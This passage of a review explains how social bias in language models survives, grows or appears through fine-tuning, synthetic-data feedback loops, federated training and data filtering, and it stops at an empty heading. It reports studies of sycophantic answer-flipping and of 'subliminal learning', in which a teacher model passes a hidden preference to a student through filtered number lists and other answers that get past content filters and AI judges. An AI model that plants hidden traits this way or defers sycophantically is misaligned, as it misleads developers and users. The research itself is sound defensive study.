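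It is unlikely that only cognitive biases survive fine-tuning. The link between names and nationalities is a social bias, and it appeared in BART's summaries after fine-tuning on three datasets. Itzhak and colleagues included stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group among their 32 biases, but their clustering used all 32 together. Repeating the clustering separately for social and cognitive biases would be an easy way to look for a difference.

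Differences in measurement probably explain part of the older disagreement. Mackraz and colleagues review several studies that found little correlation between bias in BERT-like models before fine-tuning and bias afterward, and cite the explanation that researchers had used incompatible tests for the two. A sentence-completion test and a classifier's error rates can indicate different levels of bias even if nothing inside the model has changed. Steed and colleagues partly checked this by giving RoBERTa the same sentence-completion tests before and after fine-tuning. In the regression for the biographies, the model's bias before fine-tuning still did not significantly predict its bias afterward once they controlled for the share of women, so mismatched tests are not a good explanation of their main result.

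A study's conclusion also depends on whether it measures the pattern or the size of a bias. BART's errors fell sharply, but their distribution stayed much the same. Two other findings are consistent with this. Women's share rose less for manual jobs than for other jobs in OLMo's stories, and activations from before and after post-training were nearly interchangeable in three small models. Fine-tuning can change how often a bias appears, and even its overall direction, while leaving many of the underlying associations in place.

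The warning on the model cards is therefore too broad if "this bias" means bias from pretraining and "all" means every possible task, since the fine-tuning data alone could account for nearly the whole pattern in the biographies. The warning is well supported if it means only that pretraining bias may carry over. A developer can't avoid the problem just by keeping mentions of sensitive groups out of the fine-tuning data. For example, a company that trains a comment filter on text that never mentions gay people still needs to test it on harmless comments that do.

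## Bias that fine-tuning introduces

Fine-tuning can also produce biases that the base model did not show. The datasets are often tiny compared with the pretraining corpus, a few thousand examples against trillions of tokens. They can still introduce bias because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and trains only on the new examples.

Suppose a base model continues "The engineer said that" with "she" 20% of the time and "he" otherwise, while half of the fine-tuning examples have "she". In the simplest case, one adjustable number controls the choice: the log-odds of "she", or ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Each training step changes it by

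change = learning rate × (share of "she" in the examples − *p*)

With a learning rate of 0.1, *p* rises from 20% to about 37% after 40 steps and 47% after 100. The pretraining text affects this result only by setting the starting point. The 100 steps would have the same effect whether the model learned its 20% from a thousand sentences or a billion. At 32 examples a step, they use 3,200 sentences. Adding those sentences to a million pretraining sentences about engineers would have raised the share of "she" from 20% to only 20.1%.

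A bias that appears after fine-tuning may be new to the model, or it may have been latent, meaning that the model learned the association in pretraining but did not show it in its outputs. The remedy depends on which it is, because a latent bias can appear even after developers remove the suspect content from the fine-tuning data, as it did with RoBERTa and the word "gay". Researchers can also look for a latent association directly in the base model's activations.

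### Partisan tweets

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, 2023) had models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are" and used a classifier to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. They then fine-tuned 12 small GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. The table shows how much more likely "We are" sentences were than "They are" sentences to be positive, and how much more likely "They are" sentences were to be negative.

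| | "We are": positive | "They are": negative |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written web text | 68% | 69% |
| Models before fine-tuning | 86% | 82% |
| Models after fine-tuning | 361% | 550% |

These percentages come from logistic regression, so they describe odds, and the differences in probability are smaller. If 30% of a model's "We are" sentences were negative and the odds were 550% higher for "They are" sentences, about 74% of those would be negative, roughly two and a half times the share.

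To test whether the tweets' content caused the increase in bias, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on edited versions of the data. Removing half of the positive "We are" sentences, half of the negative "They are" sentences, or half of both made little difference. Removing all the sentences of both kinds lowered the biases to about the original model's level or below, and the preference for "we" almost disappeared. These sentences therefore caused the increase, and half of them were enough to produce most of it.

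For most of these models, fine-tuning increased a bias they already showed. The BLOOMZ models, however, showed no significant hostility towards "them" until they were fine-tuned on the tweets. BLOOMZ is an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, and most BLOOM models do show that hostility. The tweets may therefore have taught BLOOMZ a new bias or restored one that instruction tuning had suppressed, and the experiment can't show which.

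### Sycophancy and other misleading cues

Ordinary post-training seems to make models much easier to mislead. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with seven to nine billion parameters. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C, a distracting fact, worked examples with wrong answers, or an invented earlier reply by the assistant. They count a question as a "flip" if the model answers it correctly without the cue but chooses the cue's wrong answer with it.

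| Model family | Flips, base | Flips, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the base model almost never followed the cues. Some of the difference could come from how flips are counted, because a model can flip only if it answers correctly without the cue, and base models may get fewer answers right in this format. But the difference in accuracy would have to be extreme to explain the gap between 5,950 flips and 11.

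A base model might still represent the cue internally without acting on it. To check, the researchers took the questions on which the tuned model had flipped its answer or resisted the cue, gave the same prompts to the base model, and looked for a direction in its activations that separated the two groups. They scored each direction by the probability that a random flipped question would rank above a random resisted one, so 0.5 is chance level. Because flipped questions may be harder, they repeated the test without the cues and subtracted that score from the original.

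The cue added only 0.01 to 0.09 to the scores of the four base models. In the tuned models, the corresponding directions scored 0.20 to 0.31 above random ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning strengthens the direction three- to fivefold, though it is "not literally absent" from base models. The multiple is rough because the base models were compared with the same questions without cues, while the tuned models were compared with random directions. Tuning also rotates the direction, leaving the base and tuned versions nearly at right angles, with a cosine of only 0.04 to 0.10.

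Whether the susceptibility is already latent in the base model depends on the cue. When the user suggested an answer, the base models' activations separated the two groups with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.54 without the cue, so tuning seems to build on something already there. For five other cues, the base models averaged 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it, while the tuned models reached 0.73. Those biases look mostly new, though the test can only detect linear directions. Raters' preference for agreeable answers may help explain why tuned models defer to a user's suggestion, but it does not explain well why they follow a distracting fact.

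Qwen is the exception, since its base model flipped more often than its tuned one. According to Qwen's technical report, its developers used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter and balance the pretraining data and to generate some of it. The "base" model may therefore have acquired some effects of post-training from that data. Gupta and colleagues raise this possibility, but their comparison can't test it. If it is right, comparing such models before and after post-training will understate the effects of post-training.

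### New gender asymmetries

Post-training may also overcorrect. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) asked three OpenAI models to imagine who wrote short, misspelled sentences in the style of a schoolchild. Half of the sentences contained a feminine stereotype and half a masculine one, such as "I love playing fotbal! Im practicing with my cosin Michael". GPT-3.5 attributed that sentence to a girl all ten times. The table shows how often the models' answers went against the stereotype, counting a non-binary writer as half a case.

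| | Feminine sentences | Masculine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4 | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 25.0% |

When a child wrote about drawing a self-portrait of "a boy", GPT-3.5 still described the child as a girl in nine of ten attempts. Five of its nine explanations for this mentioned diversity.

In a second series, GPT-4 rated whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Its average rating was 4.2 for abusing a man and 1 for abusing a woman, but its ratings for torturing a man or a woman did not differ significantly (4.7 and 4.25). In a longer story about a bomb disposal expert, it rated a woman's violence against a man 6.4 and a man's violence against a woman 1.75. When GPT-4 was asked to rank the acts by how wrong they were, its ranking did not depend on gender.

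Fulgu and Capraro attribute these asymmetries to fine-tuning. They argue that models with only pretraining tend to be less inclusive, and that the gap appeared for abuse, which is central to debates about gender equality, but not for torture. They also consider the training text an unlikely source, because few people would judge harassment worse than killing.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but their design cannot show that fine-tuning was the cause, because they tested only finished models. Web text also discusses abuse mostly as something that men do to women, so a model could learn the difference between abuse and torture from which words appear together. A model's explanation of its own answer is also weak evidence, because "diversity" may just be a plausible reply to a question about an unexpected girl. Stage-by-stage studies of OLMo give better support for the hypothesis about the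 imagined writers, since women's share of characters rose during post-training, but there are no comparable studies of GPT-4's moral ratings.

The pattern varies among newer models. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, repeated the tests on ten models released since April 2025. Two models attributed masculine sentences to girls significantly more often than feminine ones to boys, though for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was no longer significant after excluding sentences that stated the child's gender. Three models did the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, attributed 31% of feminine sentences to boys and 1% of masculine sentences to girls.

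The moral ratings also weaken the argument from torture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits it perfectly, with an average of 1.48 for abusing a woman and 7 for each of the other three acts. But GPT-5.5 had large gaps for both acts (1.04 and 6.10 for abuse, 1.22 and 5.44 for torture), and Mistral Small 4 had a significant gap only for torture. Three models gave the same rating to everything. The general direction of the bias is fairly common, but GPT-4's result is unusually extreme. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) reports that six further models all rated violence against men as more acceptable than violence against women, but their gap in the bomb disposal story was between 0 and 0.88 points, compared with GPT-4's 4.65.

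Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) include a comparison with a base model in *Harsher on Male?*. They wrote 1,298 pairs of messages in which someone describes their own bad behaviour and asks for an opinion. In one pair, the writer has secretly listened to a partner's private recordings. The two messages in a pair differ only in the writer's gender and, for couples, the partner's. All ten leading models in the main test were harsher on men. The table gives results for two versions of Qwen3 4B; positive numbers mean harsher treatment of men.

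| Men minus women | Couples, base | Couples, instruction-tuned | Public disputes, base | Public disputes, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers placing full blame on the writer | 7.5 points | 25.6 points | 9.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Share of answer spent instructing or accusing | 13.0 points | 25.3 points | 1.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Punitive words per answer | −1.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

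Most of the gaps already exist in the base model and grow after instruction tuning, so this asymmetry seems more like an existing bias that tuning amplified than a new one. The results for punitive words don't fit this pattern as well, because tuning reversed a small gap against women in messages about couples and shrank the gap against men in public disputes. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, from the Qwen family, whose base models may already have been influenced by post-training.

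### When a model's text trains the next model

Much fine-tuning data now comes from other models, so bias can pass from each model to the next. A developer trains a model on a corpus, the model generates new text, and the developer includes that text in the corpus for the next model.

Suppose women are 30% of the engineers in human text, and their share in each model's output is 0.8 times their share in its training data. The first model, trained on human text, therefore has a share of 24%. If the next corpus is half human text and half this model's output, women are 27% of its engineers, and the second model's share is 0.8 × 27% = 21.6%. The table continues this calculation and adds a version in which each new corpus contains only the previous model's output.

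| Model | Half human text | No human text |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Second | 21.6% | 19.2% |
| Third | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| Fifth | 20.1% | 9.8% |
| Eventually | 20% | 0% |

Each model adds the same proportional error in both versions. Fresh human text pulls the corpus back towards 30% every time, so the bias stabilizes, but at a worse level than the first model's. A model that exactly reproduced the shares in its data would stay at 30% with or without human text.

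Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation*, tested one round of this loop, then several. They had Llama 3.1 8B write biographies, most of them deliberately slanted, and mixed these with real ones from the collection used in the earlier experiments on occupations. They then fine-tuned the same model on 3,600 biographies, of which it had written between 0% and 50%. The fine-tuned model became better at identifying men's occupations and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for everyone, but the increase was usually larger for men.

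When the researchers repeated the process with half real and half model-written text each time, accuracy eventually fell for both sexes, and recommended salaries rose for men while falling for women. With no instruction about gender, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture, so a shortage of women in the model's text does not explain these changes.

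The direction of the bias reversed in a larger test with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. After the researchers replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with slanted synthetic ones, the model recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women. They suggest, but did not test, that earlier alignment training had made the model favour women and that the new data reinforced this. The result shows that knowing the synthetic text is slanted is not enough to predict the direction of an inherited bias.

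### What keeps the loop stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out a condition that limits the drift. They call a training method "uniformly faithful" if the bias of its outputs stays within some small amount δ of the bias in its training data, whatever mix of human and model labels those data contain. Suppose that a share *q* of the new data comes from the model. Each round adds at most δ and passes on *q* times the previous round's excess, so in simplified form the total can never exceed

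δ + *q*δ + *q*²δ + … = δ ÷ (1 − *q*)

The limit is 2δ if half the new data come from the model and 5δ if 80% do. In the engineer example, δ is 6 percentage points (30 minus 24), so the limit with half human text is 12 points. The actual drift is 10 points. The guarantee assumes that the human data and the model's share of new data stay constant over time, but both change on the web.

A model's faithfulness to the proportions in its training data depends heavily on how it picks its outputs, for the same reason that greedy decoding distorts proportions. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a dataset of pictures of women in a hospital, two-thirds labeled "nurse" and the rest "doctor", with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier that always picks the most likely label will label every new picture "nurse", so adding as many new pictures as old ones raises the share of nurse labels to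 83%. Drawing labels at random in the learned proportions keeps the share at 67%.

Their experiments broadly match this. On a collection of real pictures, a classifier's first version labelled 90% of people as women in activities where the true share was 70%. With δ at 20 points, even the 2δ limit exceeds 100%, so the theory gives no useful bound, and the share labelled as women reached 95% or more within 16 rounds. With GPT-2, the researchers compared top-p sampling with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation overall. The number of quotation marks per output, which they used as a sign of repetitive text, rose over the rounds from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

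Toxicity unexpectedly fell. The human text was toxic 23% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the first models' text. Sampling kept that figure steady, while beam search lowered it to 11.5%. A feedback loop enlarges any difference the model introduces, including differences people would welcome.

### Amplification without collapse

Bias amplification is different from "model collapse", the name under which researchers often discuss these loops. In model collapse, a model trained repeatedly on model-written text loses quality and variety, mainly because of sampling error. If 1% of articles express some view, a sample of 100 articles will include none of them 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample can't reproduce that view. Bias amplification is a drift in one direction, and it doesn't require sampling error, as the calculation about engineers shows.

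In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how fine-tuning changed GPT-2's political bias. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, then fine-tuned each new generation on articles written by the previous one. A classifier labelled 46.8% of the original model's articles right-leaning. That share rose to 53.7% after fine-tuning on the balanced human articles and, with training on synthetic text, to 67.6% by the sixth generation, then levelled off. The writing also deteriorated, and by the tenth generation some articles mostly repeated the words "the president".

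Two measures each stopped the drift and prevented collapse. Keeping a random 10% of the real articles in every round left 41.9% of the articles right-leaning at the tenth generation, and adding each new dataset to all the earlier ones left 42.7%. Training much longer on each dataset, which had worked for Taori and Hashimoto's beam search, helped only in the early generations and made the writing worse.

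Keeping real articles in the training data did not prevent amplification when the experiment started from centrist articles only. The text stayed coherent, but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that preventing collapse does not prevent amplification. But every real article they kept was centrist, so keeping them pulled the model towards 100% centrist. Real text keeps a model near that text's own political balance, which helps only when that balance is the desired one.

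The study's design limits what it shows about ordinary synthetic data in two ways. The models generated their articles with deterministic decoding, whose output Taori and Hashimoto found unstable, so random sampling might have produced less drift. The classifier was also trained on coherent human journalism, so its labels for the near-gibberish in later generations mean little.

Wang and colleagues also looked for separate causes inside the model. Weight changes in 3,243 of 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in political slant, and those in 1,033 correlated with changes in quality, with 389 neurons in both groups. About 364 would overlap by chance, so the result is consistent with separate mechanisms. It does not show that any of these neurons caused either problem.

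### Biased private data in a shared model

Hospitals or banks that can't share their records can still train a model together through federated learning. A central server sends each participant a copy of the model, each participant fine-tunes its copy on private data, and the server combines the changes and sends out the result. If one of three equal participants increases a parameter by 6 and the others don't change it, averaging increases the shared parameter by 2. Averaging dilutes one participant's bias but passes some of it on to everyone, and nobody else can inspect the data it came from.

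Zhao, Fang and colleagues, in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, simulated this with three participants. Clean data consisted of ordinary instructions and answers, and biased data contained stereotyped answers. The table shows how many percentage points the shared model's final CrowS-Pairs score was from the ideal 50% when the server used simple averaging.

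| | Before fine-tuning | None biased | One biased | Two biased | All biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 19.7 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| Mistral | 18.9 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Phi 3 | 17.0 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 17.3 |

One biased participant raised the score by 2 to 3.2 points compared with none. The increase appears in all four models, so it is probably real, but it is small relative to the bias the models started with. Unexpectedly, one biased participant had a larger effect than three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model has difficulty reconciling conflicting data. Noise is at least as plausible, since each figure averages only three runs and changing the random seed can move such scores by several points.

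They also report that bias is 5% to 7% higher when every participant has a mixture of clean and biased data than when some participants hold all the biased data. Their figures show the opposite for FedAdam, one of the three methods they used to combine the changes. The mixed arrangement scored lower in all 16 FedAdam comparisons across the four models and two benchmarks.

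## How far filtering and rebalancing the data reduce bias

Developers can try to prevent bias by changing the text before training. To succeed completely, they would have to recognise the biased text, remove it without creating a new skew, and leave nothing from which the model could learn the same bias. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out, including lists of banned words, lists of banned websites, and classifiers that score text for toxicity or quality. Few recent reports come with the code for their filters, so outsiders can seldom check what was removed.

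### Recognising biased text

Most filters evaluate one document or sentence at a time, but many stereotypes exist only in the proportions of a whole corpus. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 articles that each describe one engineer, 8,000 about men and 2,000 about women, while women are 30% of real engineers. If every article is accurate and polite, a toxicity filter would keep them all. To raise women's share to 30% by deletion, developers would have to discard 3,333 harmless articles about men, and the content of an individual article would not show whether to discard it.

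Bias can remain in a corpus after filtering, as it did in C4, a filtered web corpus from 2019. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned certain ethnic groups. Near "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". A model pretrained on C4 had a matching bias when it had to choose, for example, whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The researchers did not show that the difference in word counts caused the model's answers. The gap was 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles. Some of the gap may come from accurate reports of wars, which a toxicity filter should not remove.

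Even openly hostile text is hard to count. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found toxic language in 0.01% of C4's documents with a word list and in 5.75% with a classifier. The word-list figure is low partly because C4's developers had already filtered the dataset by banned words. The classifier figure may be high because a document counted as toxic if it contained a single toxic sentence.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among the sentences that all four passed, a separate safety model flagged 2,948 as toxic or as harmful portrayals of a group. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary text is probably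 lower.

### What else a filter removes

C4's developers discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page with a program trained on tweets. They found that the filter had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations. In samples of 50 removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

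After filtering, 0.07% of C4's pages were in African American English. The removal rates imply that the share was about 0.11% before the word list was applied, so restoring every page the list removed would still have left very little of the dialect. Either the web crawl and C4's other filters had already missed most of it, or the dialect classifier, which was trained on tweets, fails to recognise it on web pages.

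Developers of newer open corpora have replaced or supplemented such lists:

- *Dolma* (2024) describes classifiers trained on forum comments that people had labelled as hateful or obscene. The developers also measured how often the classifiers marked English from different countries as toxic.
- *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) sets the toxicity threshold separately for each source, with a filter for web pages and none for scientific papers.
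- *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, describes removing the most toxic 5% of documents in each of nine languages.
- *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a banned-word filter for web addresses, followed by rules about matters such as length.

The method in *Apertus* prevents a toxicity filter from removing far more of one language than another, but it does not protect dialects within a language. The filter could also still exclude a sex-education site because its web address contains a banned word. *Data Caricatures* reports that modern open corpora often still underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language.

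How much text a filter removes matters as much as whether it removes mentions of some groups more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on web pages and counted the mentions of people with Wikipedia articles that the filters removed. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures and includes people from both Western and post-colonial backgrounds.

| Filter | Western men removed | Western women removed | Women's share of remaining mentions |
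|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5% |
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 21.2% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 24.7% |

The researchers' conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for the word list and the toxicity classifier, but these remove so little text that women's share hardly changes. The quality filters remove far more text, and more of it is about men. A developer who audited only the toxicity filter would miss this larger change. The count covers only famous people and doesn't measure how the remaining text describes women.

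### Reweighting and counterfactual copies

Developers can also change the proportions without deleting anything. In *reweighting*, each text counts for more or less during training:

weight = desired share ÷ actual share

If women are 20% of the engineers in a corpus and the developer wants 50%, reweighting gives each text about a woman a weight of 2.5 and each text about a man 0.625. This works poorly for rare groups. If only 10 of 1,000 articles are about women, each needs a weight of 50, so half of what the model learns about engineers comes from ten articles and it also learns their writers' quirks. Reweighting also doesn't change how the texts describe women.

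*Counterfactual data augmentation* changes the descriptions too. Researchers use a program to copy each sentence with the group changed, then train the model on both versions. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of "the guy programmed at his computer", which becomes "the woman programmed at her computer". The researchers selected news sentences that contained both a gendered word or name and one of 60 occupations, added the swapped copies, and continued BERT's pretraining on the combined set. In such data, every job appears equally often with each gender and in the same kinds of sentence.

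Even this example is not a perfect swap, because "guy" is more casual than "woman". Mechanical swapping can also produce false statements about real people, or sentences that describe men as pregnant. To swap nationality or religion, a program would have to change names, places and customs together.

### Proxies

A *proxy* is a detail that indicates a person's group without naming it. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 profiles of men and 1,000 of women, each with a manager's verdict on whether the person deserved promotion. The two groups were equally able, but managers approved 60% of the men and 30% of the women, regardless of their hobbies. The company adds a copy of every profile with the pronouns swapped and the verdict unchanged. Now 45% of the profiles with "he" and 45% of those with "she" are approved, so the pronoun no longer helps the model predict the verdict.

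The hobbies still indicate gender. Suppose 40% of the men and 5% of the women mention rugby, 5% of the men and 40% of the women mention netball, and nobody mentions both. Of the 450 people who mention rugby, 400 are men and 50 are women, so managers approved 240 + 15 = 255 of them, or 57%. The rate is 33% for netball and 45% for everyone else. The table shows the average approval rates if the model learns such patterns exactly. In the third row, profiles keep first names, which match the person's gender 95% of the time.

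| Information the model uses | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pronouns | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Hobbies | 49% | 41% | 8 points |
| First names | 57% | 33% | 24 points |
| Nothing related to gender | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

The swapped copies also make the problem harder to detect. Every rugby player now appears once as "he" and once as "she", so a search of the new data for gendered hobbies would find none. But among real employees, more men than women play rugby, so a model that favours rugby players would still favour men. The company could delete hobbies and names, but a long profile contains many weaker clues to gender, some of them relevant to the job. Correcting the managers' verdicts would remove the cause, but nobody knows what the right verdicts were.

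Real models also pick up such clues. This is why equalising the number of men and women in the occupational biographies hardly changed a classifier's bias, but deleting gendered words reduced it.

### Why removing all toxic text can backfire

Toxicity filters make base models less toxic. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out the most toxic 9% of the Pile corpus lowered a combined score for toxic writing by about 18%. One part of that score, a measure of bias between groups, fell from 4.6 to 2.9. The model also became about 1% worse at identifying toxic text.

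A developer who plans further training may still want some toxic text in the corpus. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained billion-parameter models on C4, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They held the amount of C4 text constant and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25%. They then tried to make each model less toxic, for example by "steering" it, which means shifting its activations away from a direction associated with toxic text during generation. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two prompt sets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP).

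| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 | 31 | 46 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32 | 29 | 31 | 25 |
| Instruction tuning | 39 | 38 | 28 | 26 |
| Preference training | 39 | 27 | 30 | 13 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 | 13 | 7 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it before any correction, but less toxic after every correction. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so a rare concept shares its direction with unrelated ones. They argue that more examples give toxicity a more distinct direction, which developers can suppress with less damage to everything else. Consistent with this, classifiers detected toxic text slightly better from the activations of a model trained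 with 4chan posts. Steering helped most when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and helped less at higher percentages.

The steering rows make the mixed model look better than it should, because strong steering damaged its general ability to predict text more than it damaged the C4 model's. It is fairer to compare the mixed model under weak steering with the C4 model under medium steering, where the mixed model was damaged slightly less. In that comparison, the mixed model scored 16 on ToxiGen and the C4 model scored 28, but both scored about 20 on RTP. The preference training results are more impressive, because scores improved on both sets with little difference in general ability.

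Li and colleagues call their result a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. That claim is too strong, because they tested only one small model size, one forum and about 20 to 26 billion tokens. They also measured toxicity, not stereotyping. A stereotype about nurses is not rare in an ordinary corpus, so adding more sexist text might strengthen it without making it easier to correct. The experiment does show that a less toxic base model does not always lead to a less toxic finished model.

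### Bias in data that look unrelated

A model can also pick up a preference from text in which no reader would notice it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining replies. The student often then names the owl as its favourite animal.

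One proposed explanation is that making "owl" more probable in a model also makes certain numbers slightly more probable. Training another copy of the model on those numbers would then make "owl" more probable in that copy too. A content filter can't remove this signal, because the numbers mean nothing by themselves.

Later work has replicated the effect and found limits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports strong transfer of a preference for cats in a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans".

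*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports no transfer in Llama 3.1. In Qwen, transfer depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, and in 12.9% with an empty one. The untrained model did so in 8.9%.

Nief and colleagues also concluded that the effect arises only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Feng and colleagues disproved this by showing that a student whose parameters were all trained also strongly acquired a teacher model's preference for cats when it was trained on 500,000 of the teacher's number lists. With 25,800 lists, a fully trained student chose the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest possible LoRA module. Penalties that keep a model close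 to its original parameters also increased transfer, although developers might expect them to prevent it. The same dataset can therefore pass on a preference in one training run and be nearly harmless in another.

A related effect, "phantom transfer", occurs with data closer to ordinary synthetic data. The teacher prefers, for example, the United Kingdom, and answers everyday requests. Rules and an AI judge that is given the preference then remove every answer that seems to hint at it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, sometimes even when they are a different model from the teacher. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that people and AI judges can often identify the preference from subtle traces in those answers, so the preference is transferred partly because the filters miss these traces.

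These experiments concern favourite animals, countries, religions and politicians, so they do not show that a stereotype about women or Muslims passes through lists of numbers. Still, a developer who trains a student model on another model's text has reason to test the trained student as well as the text. The developer also has reason to prefer a teacher whose base model differs from the student's, because transfer through numbers is much weaker between different base models.

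### The case for changing the data anyway

Data safeguards can be worthwhile even when they are incomplete. Toxicity filtering reduced the amount of toxic text models wrote, swapping pronouns near stereotyped professions during pretraining narrowed a gender gap, and the strictest educational filter among the 25 pretraining recipes lowered one stereotype score. Some problems also have no good remedy after training. If a crawl and its filters leave out nearly everything written in a dialect, the developer has to collect more text, because adjusting the finished model can't recover what is missing.

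Auditing a filter also takes far fewer resources than retraining a model. Before training, developers can compare how much text the filter removes by and about different groups. Dodge and colleagues recommend against banned-word lists and ask developers to document what they exclude as well as what they include. They also suggest choosing sources with less bias, but doubt that this could control many kinds of bias at once. Changing the data to reduce bias is most practical in fine-tuning, where a dataset may be small enough for people to read much of it.

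### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions or as safety components of certain regulated products. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Providers must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article sets no numerical limit on bias. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk by default, but a recruitment tool built on one can be.

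These duties will start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates get a grace period as long as their design does not change significantly. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

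The amendments kept Article 10's main requirements for data and moved one related rule into a new Article 4a. This rule lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. Providers must protect the data, share it with nobody and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Without data on ethnicity, a company can hardly test whether postcodes act as a proxy for it. Article 4a also gives this permission to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias.

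## How far training and editing the model reduce bias

Developers can also reduce bias by changing the model instead of the data. Most of this work happens in preference training, which rewards some answers over others. Editing parameters directly or adding an instruction to the prompt takes much less computation. All of these methods start with a model that has already learned the associations in its pretraining text.

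### Why preference training keeps the base model's leanings

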